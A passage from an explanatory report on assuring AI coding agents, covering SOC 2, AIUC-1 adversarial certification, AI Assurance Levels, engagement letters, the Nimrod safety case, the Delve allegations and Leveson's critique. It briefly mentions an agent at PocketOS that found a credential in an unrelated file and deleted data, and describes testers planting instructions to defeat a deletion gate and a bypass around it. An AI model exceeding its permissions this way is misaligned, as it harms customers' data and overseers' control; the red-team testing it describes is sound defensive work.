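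The timetable is also slow. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the separate criteria for describing a system. In the meantime, the fictional company could ask its accountant to use the new criteria early, or write its own commitments about the agent into its system description so that the accountant has to test them.

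### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, auditing and insurance. Schellman, an assessment firm that audits against the standard, argues that agents need their own standard because an agent's mistake can spread through several connected systems before anyone can retrain the model.

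AIUC-1 certification differs from SOC 2 mainly in that testers attack the agent. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had undergone more than 900 technical tests for problems such as invented facts, unsafe content and planted instructions.

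A large set of tests can include relatively few of any one kind. If 900 tests were spread evenly over nine kinds of failure, each kind would get 100. A clean record on 100 tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The fictional company's customer should ask how many tests involved an attempt to destroy data, and how many of those attempts succeeded.

Quarterly testing is more frequent than annual reporting, but the agent may still change faster than it is tested. If the gate had a new version each week, one test a quarter would cover one version in 13. Sensiba, another assessment firm, notes that AIUC also updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. This helps keep the tests relevant but makes certificates from different quarters harder to compare.

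AIUC also decides who may audit against its standard. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba has since received provisional accreditation. AI Era's online wiki entry *AIUC-1* describes an unusual split in which the auditor gathers and reports the evidence and AIUC issues the certificate. If that is right, AIUC writes the rules, approves the auditors, awards the certificates and has an interest in selling more of them. A separate accreditor would be better placed to remove a lenient auditor because it would not lose business if fewer companies earned certificates.

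AIUC's insurance business could, however, give it a reason to be strict, because an insurer that covers the agents it certifies will pay when one of them destroys a customer's data. The strength of that incentive depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance, how much it pays out and whether it covers this kind of harm. A customer who wants to rely on it should ask to see the policy.

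In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer the two examinations together. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) calls this a combined assurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 can show whether staff ran a control throughout a period, and AIUC-1 can show whether an attacker can defeat it. For the fictional company, the SOC 2 part could cover the log, the access rights and the procedure for changing the gate. In the AIUC-1 part, testers could send the agent planted instructions.

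Buying both examinations does not guarantee that everything is covered, although the sellers use the word "comprehensive". If neither the SOC 2 description nor the AIUC-1 tests include scripts that delete files without passing through the gate, the company can get good results from both while that bypass remains open. The company should give both sets of assessors the same system diagram and ask them to mark what they will not examine.

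A customer with one narrow question may need neither. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, an accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes this for AI on the grounds that SOC reports were not designed to check matters such as accuracy or bias. Sensiba sells such reports, but the method would suit the gate. The company and its customer could agree that the accountant will send 300 unauthorised requests to a test copy and report how many got through. The customer would then have to decide whether that number was acceptable.

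### AI Assurance Levels

None of these products is designed for a customer who suspects serious deception. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and set out what the auditor assumes about deception at each one. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies that build the most capable AI models.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
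| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, with some safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, records of incidents and decisions, and interviews across the company | That the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and that the samples are representative |
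| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and the right to examine any system, decision or member of staff | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, since the company may be trying hard to cheat |

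An auditor at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, so it can catch a company that reported only its best results. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

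The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper projected that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Two of its many co-authors work for AIUC, which could gain from more demand for audits, though the paper notes that co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

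The fictional company is far smaller than those Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but its customers can still use the last column of the table. A customer who worries only about honest mistakes can accept an examination that relies on the company's records. One who thinks an engineer may have relabelled the two misses needs at least an assessor who repeats the labelling from the customer's own list. A customer who fears that the whole company is hiding deletions needs an assessor who collects evidence from systems the company does not control. The customer can often provide that evidence, since its own database keeps a log.

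A longer examination also needs a method for deciding what to ask and whom to interview. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype with a chart of who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, interview questions for each person, a scoring guide for good practice and a report template. The team tried it on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, then interviewed six experts about it.

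Kim and colleagues found early signs that their method was usable in different organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. The evidence is thin, because the researchers tested their own method on only two systems, neither of them a coding agent. They use "assurance" to mean a constructive process that runs throughout development and ends in recommendations, unlike an audit after release. Such a process should help prevention, but if the assessor has helped redesign the gate, the company should hire someone else for the final opinion.

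### What to settle in the engagement letter

The engagement letter is the contract between the company and the assessor. The company has the most influence over the examination at this point, and a customer who can see the letter will learn a lot about how seriously to take the report. For the coding agent, the letter should answer these questions:

| Question | A good answer for the fictional company |
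|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Fewer than one in ten unauthorised changes that the agent attempts on the customer's listed systems take effect, whether or not they reach the gate |
| Who supplies the records? | The assessor takes the logs directly from the gate and the target systems, and the approved-work list directly from the customer |
| How much will the assessor check? | All 58 refusals, a software comparison of every destructive change, and 300 planted requests |
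| Who writes the planted requests? | The assessor, who keeps them from the gate's engineers until the test is over |
| May the assessor follow up a surprise? | Yes, including in systems that the original plan left out |
| What happens if the company changes the gate? | It tells the assessor the same day and keeps a copy of the old version |
| Can the company edit the report? | It can correct facts and remove secrets, but the assessor can disclose that something is missing |
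| Who sees the result? | Customers see the full report and the public sees a summary, whatever the conclusion |
| When does the conclusion lapse? | When the company changes the agent's model, loosens a rule or removes the 48-hour delay |

Several of these answers follow Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. They also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They think an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

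The letter should also require the report to include any reduction in scope made partway through the examination, and the reason for it. For example, the assessor might discover the bypass in the second week, and the company might then ask to limit the examination to requests that reach the gate. The company might have a good reason, such as a plan to close the bypass and test it separately. But if it can make this change without disclosing it, its customers will receive a favourable report about only the part of the system that worked.

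The company should pay in advance for a second round of tests, in addition to the assessor's fixed fee. Otherwise, it may decide that a repair is good enough without anyone checking.

### What to ask of the finished report

A customer usually sees the report long after the company has signed the letter, and may have only an hour to read it. These questions would be a good use of the time:

- Does the report cover the agent and the version of the gate that the customer uses?
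- When did the period end, and what has the company changed since?
- Which suppliers and routes to the data does the description leave out, and which precautions does it expect the customer to take?
- Who gave the assessor the list from which the sample came, and did anyone check that it was complete?
- How many items did the assessor test, and how many of them gave the control a chance to fail?
- Did anyone try to defeat the control, and how many attempts succeeded?
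- What exceptions did the assessor find, and has anyone independent confirmed the repairs?
- Who chose, paid and accredited the assessor?
- How likely is it that a useless control would have earned the same report?

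## Recognising good evidence for a failing control

An unsafe system can have a finished safety case. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

### What the Nimrod safety case got wrong

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and that a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct ignited it. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the valve that released the fuel and the duct were both working as designed.

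The design itself was dangerous, and since 2002 the armed forces had required safety cases in order to find such dangers. The manual sets out how the Nimrod's safety case differed from the aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in this area | The area had no such equipment |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
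| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the fleet had about one leak a fortnight |

If the figure in the last row applied to a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The figure may have applied to a single coupling, but according to the manual, it was still far too optimistic.

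The safety case also missed the likely route of the fuel. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again.

A mechanic or crew member could have corrected most of these errors in minutes. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' base helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a site belonging to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

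Describing imaginary fire equipment may have done more harm than leaving the page blank because, as the manual points out, a reader who believes a system will put out the fire has less reason to think hard about how a fire might start.

### Who wrote it and who checked it

BAE Systems did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

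BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much of the work was unfinished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

The safety case therefore appeared to have passed through three organisations, although none of them had checked it properly. All three also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

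The companies said little when the review appeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report.

### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority.

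Under his recommendations, the engineers at the fictional company should write the assurance case, and someone outside their team should judge it.

Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors for examining the process behind a safety case rather than its substance. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice.

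The reforms did not end the problem. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military aircraft, writes in its manual that safety cases are too often just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The manual still uses the name "safety case".

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for examinations such as SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, accused the company of arranging worthless security reports. The author claims to work for one of Delve's customers.

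Both sides agree that Delve gave customers pre-written policies, forms and minutes of board meetings, that it offered to put them in touch with audit firms from its own network, and that the reports shared much of their wording. They disagree about what this amounted to.

DeepDelver alleges that customers could adopt evidence of meetings and tests that never took place. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review and that the audit firms approved them without real checks. DeepDelver also says a public "trust page" listed a full set of security measures before the customer had done any work. Reportedly, more than half of those measures did not exist, and the page did not change when the work was finished.

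DeepDelver reports that Delve's offer fell from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Even if the whole fee had gone to that test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place, though the trust page listed one. Plants in Gujarat also paid less for an audit than a proper one cost.

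In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies that it fakes evidence or issues reports. It says that its documents are templates customers must review and correct, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor. Delve attributes the similar wording to the standard sets of controls that most such companies use.

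In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, again dispute the claims. According to a summary of their post, they allege that an attacker bought access to the platform to take internal data. They also offered customers free repeat audits, began rebuilding the auditor network and halted all automation that touched the auditors' work. A company might take these steps to reassure worried customers even if it had done nothing wrong.

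The central allegations remain disputed. Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest reports on standard controls would also look alike. If DeepDelver described the trust page accurately, it would be much stronger evidence, because readers can't learn anything about the work from a page that is the same before and after it. DeepDelver also admits adopting policies known to be inaccurate, so by this account some customers took part in misleading their own customers.

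In an established case of the same kind of failure, the Nimrod review found that QinetiQ had approved reports it had not read. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them, even though those companies had no part in the approval.

The accounting profession has responded to the wider risk in the SOC 2 market. American audit firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reviewers need to identify the risks that come with a growing volume of SOC 2 work. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* notes that a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm that signed ten reports a week could issue about 780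 before anyone reviewed its work. Lema, a software vendor, sensibly advises that enrolment in peer review shows only that a firm has joined the programme.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

The Nimrod safety case may have been careless work, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the method itself is partly to blame. She argued against relying on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised her argument in a 2014 email discussion headed *NYTimes*.

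Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and those who review the argument have the same bias. She also doubts that regulators can find enough experts to judge a different argument for every system, and she prefers rules based on past accidents. In a later message, she argues that a required process avoids the bias because the company no longer chooses which information to give the regulator.

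Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees that confirmation bias is a danger and cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, also call confirmation bias a credible criticism. They reject another common complaint, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, because this is untrue of many safety cases.

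Bloomfield and Rushby also accept the diagnosis, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They make the search for doubts, or "defeaters", part of the work. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is finished only when its writers have answered every defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. The writers also keep the defeaters they have answered, so that a reviewer can see what they considered.

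If applied honestly, these rules would have stopped anyone from calling the Nimrod's safety case finished while 40% of its hazards were still open. But the ministry's team already had a safety plan and did not follow it. The doubts a search finds also depend on who is searching. A crew member would have objected at once that the duct was hot throughout the flight, but an engineer who had never flown in a Nimrod might not have thought to ask whether it was. Safety case authors can also fill the list of doubts with easy ones that they already know how to answer.

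Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness. A company can claim to have followed a required process when it has not, which is what the Delve allegations are about. Rules based on past accidents also need a history of accidents, and AI agents have a short one. That short history already supports some firm rules, such as removing any credential that could delete a live database.

The organised search for defeaters is therefore a reasonable but unproven answer to Leveson. The fictional company could test it by planting a few errors in its assurance case, such as a reference to a log that does not exist, and counting how many the reviewers find. The reviewers should include someone who uses the agent every day.

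### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work or are worth their considerable cost. Habli and colleagues treat both questions as open, and note that the same is true of most safety activities.

Leveson's 2011 paper states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", a claim that *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes and calls bold. This comparison between industries is hard to interpret because dangerous industries are the most likely to adopt safety cases, so a high accident rate may be the reason for the safety cases rather than their result. Britain, for example, introduced them for offshore oil in 1992, after 167 people died in the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform.

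Evidence from individual disasters has a similar limitation. The Nimrod review shows that a bad safety case can hide a fatal hazard, but there is no inquiry when a good safety case prevents an accident, for example by leading an engineer to move a pipe.

A direct experiment would need to be very large because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one system in 100 has a serious accident each year and safety cases would halve that rate. To have a four in five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 systems with safety cases and 4,700 without them for a year.

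Research on related questions is also thin. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little is known even about what safety experts think of the benefits and problems of assurance cases. Some researchers have proposed techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

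In a smaller experiment, researchers could plant known faults in several systems, randomly assign teams to write safety cases or follow a checklist, and count the faults each group found. This would test whether writing a safety case helps people notice hazards, though it would not measure accidents.

Until someone does this, a customer should treat a safety case as a guide to what to check, because the existence of one is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

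### Controls that are easy to document

A team can have good evidence for a control that protects poorly without anyone being dishonest. If managers and customers reward full records, the team will tend to choose controls that produce them, even when another control would prevent more harm. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the extreme form of this a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

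Bloomfield and Rushby describe backing up one component with another that a separate team has developed. This makes the whole system more reliable, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the two components might fail together. The back-up probably adds a lot of safety but much less confidence in that safety, so a team that valued only what it could prove might leave it out.

The fictional company could face the same temptation. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 requests in the quarter involved deleting a live database, and 10 of these were unauthorised. Leaving the gate aside, the company could make a member of staff sign a form for each deletion, or it could remove the agent's permission to delete live databases and have engineers carry out the 90 authorised deletions.

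| | Signed approval form | Permission removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletions stopped | 1 or 2 of the 10, if staff are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | All 10 |
| Records at the end of the quarter | 100 completed forms | One line in a list of permissions |
| What an accountant finds in a sample of 60 | 60 completed forms and no exceptions | There is nothing to sample |
| What happens if the agent acts without asking | The deletion goes ahead | The deletion fails, unless the agent finds another credential |
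| Extra work | 100 forms to read and sign | About 15 hours, at ten minutes a deletion |

The forms add documentation, but at least eight databases are deleted. An accountant who checks only that each deletion has a form would still report that the control worked every time.

Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between a measured claim and a useful one explains the mistake. "Every deletion has a signed form" is a measured claim, while "nobody deletes a live database without permission" is a useful one. The first supports the second only if the people who sign the forms also read the requests and refuse bad ones. The company could test this by planting some bad requests among the real ones.

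Evidence that removing the permission works is brief but more convincing than signed forms. A tester can use the agent's credentials to try to delete a test database under the same restriction and watch the attempt fail. Someone also has to search for other credentials, since the agent at PocketOS found one in an unrelated file. These checks take more skill than counting signatures, which may be another reason teams prefer forms.

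Forms are still useful where the agent needs the permission. The company should then judge them by how many bad requests the staff refuse.

### Sound controls that are hard to prove

A control can also be good when the evidence for it is poor. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message in the same debate about Leveson's views, points out that a system may be acceptably safe even if the argument for its safety has many flaws. The customer can reject the argument but cannot conclude that the system is dangerous because the argument is flawed.

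Secrecy often creates this problem. If the company publishes nothing about the gate's detection rules in order to hide them from attackers, a customer cannot tell whether the rules exist. Anthropic had a related difficulty when it removed much of METR's most informative evidence from a published review because rival developers might have used it.

The company can let an assessor whom the customer trusts read the rules and send its own planted requests. The assessor can then publish how many the gate caught, without saying which ones. The company can also publish a hash of the rules before the test, so the assessor can later confirm that the gate still uses the same rules.

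The main claim is safer still if it rests on controls that the company can show openly, such as removed permissions and the 48-hour delay on deletions. The secret rules then give extra protection, and the claim still holds if they leak. But a manager who wants to save money may cut the secret rules because they don't reassure customers. The company should keep testing them privately so that it knows what protection it would lose by cutting them.

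A customer who cannot see enough evidence should keep a separate backup. This costs little if the gate turns out to be sound.

### Warning signs

- **Nobody has gone to look.** The Nimrod's safety case relied on fire equipment that a visit to the aircraft would have shown to be missing.
- **The people who use the system have not seen the case.** Very few staff at the Nimrods' base knew that theirs existed.
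- **Everyday records contradict the figures.** The safety case made leaks sound very rare, while mechanics were dealing with one a fortnight.
- **People sign before the work is finished or without reading it.** BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ approved the reports unread.
- **The evidence looks complete before the work begins.** DeepDelver makes this allegation about Delve's trust pages, in an account that Delve disputes.
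- **Every doubt on the list came from the authors.** Leveson's objection applies with most force here, because the authors may have listed only the doubts they could answer.
- **Nobody has tested the people who approve requests.** In the worked example, 100 completed forms hid at least eight unauthorised deletions.
- **The owner pleads secrecy to everyone.** A company with good secret rules can show them to one trusted assessor, as the owner of the gate could.
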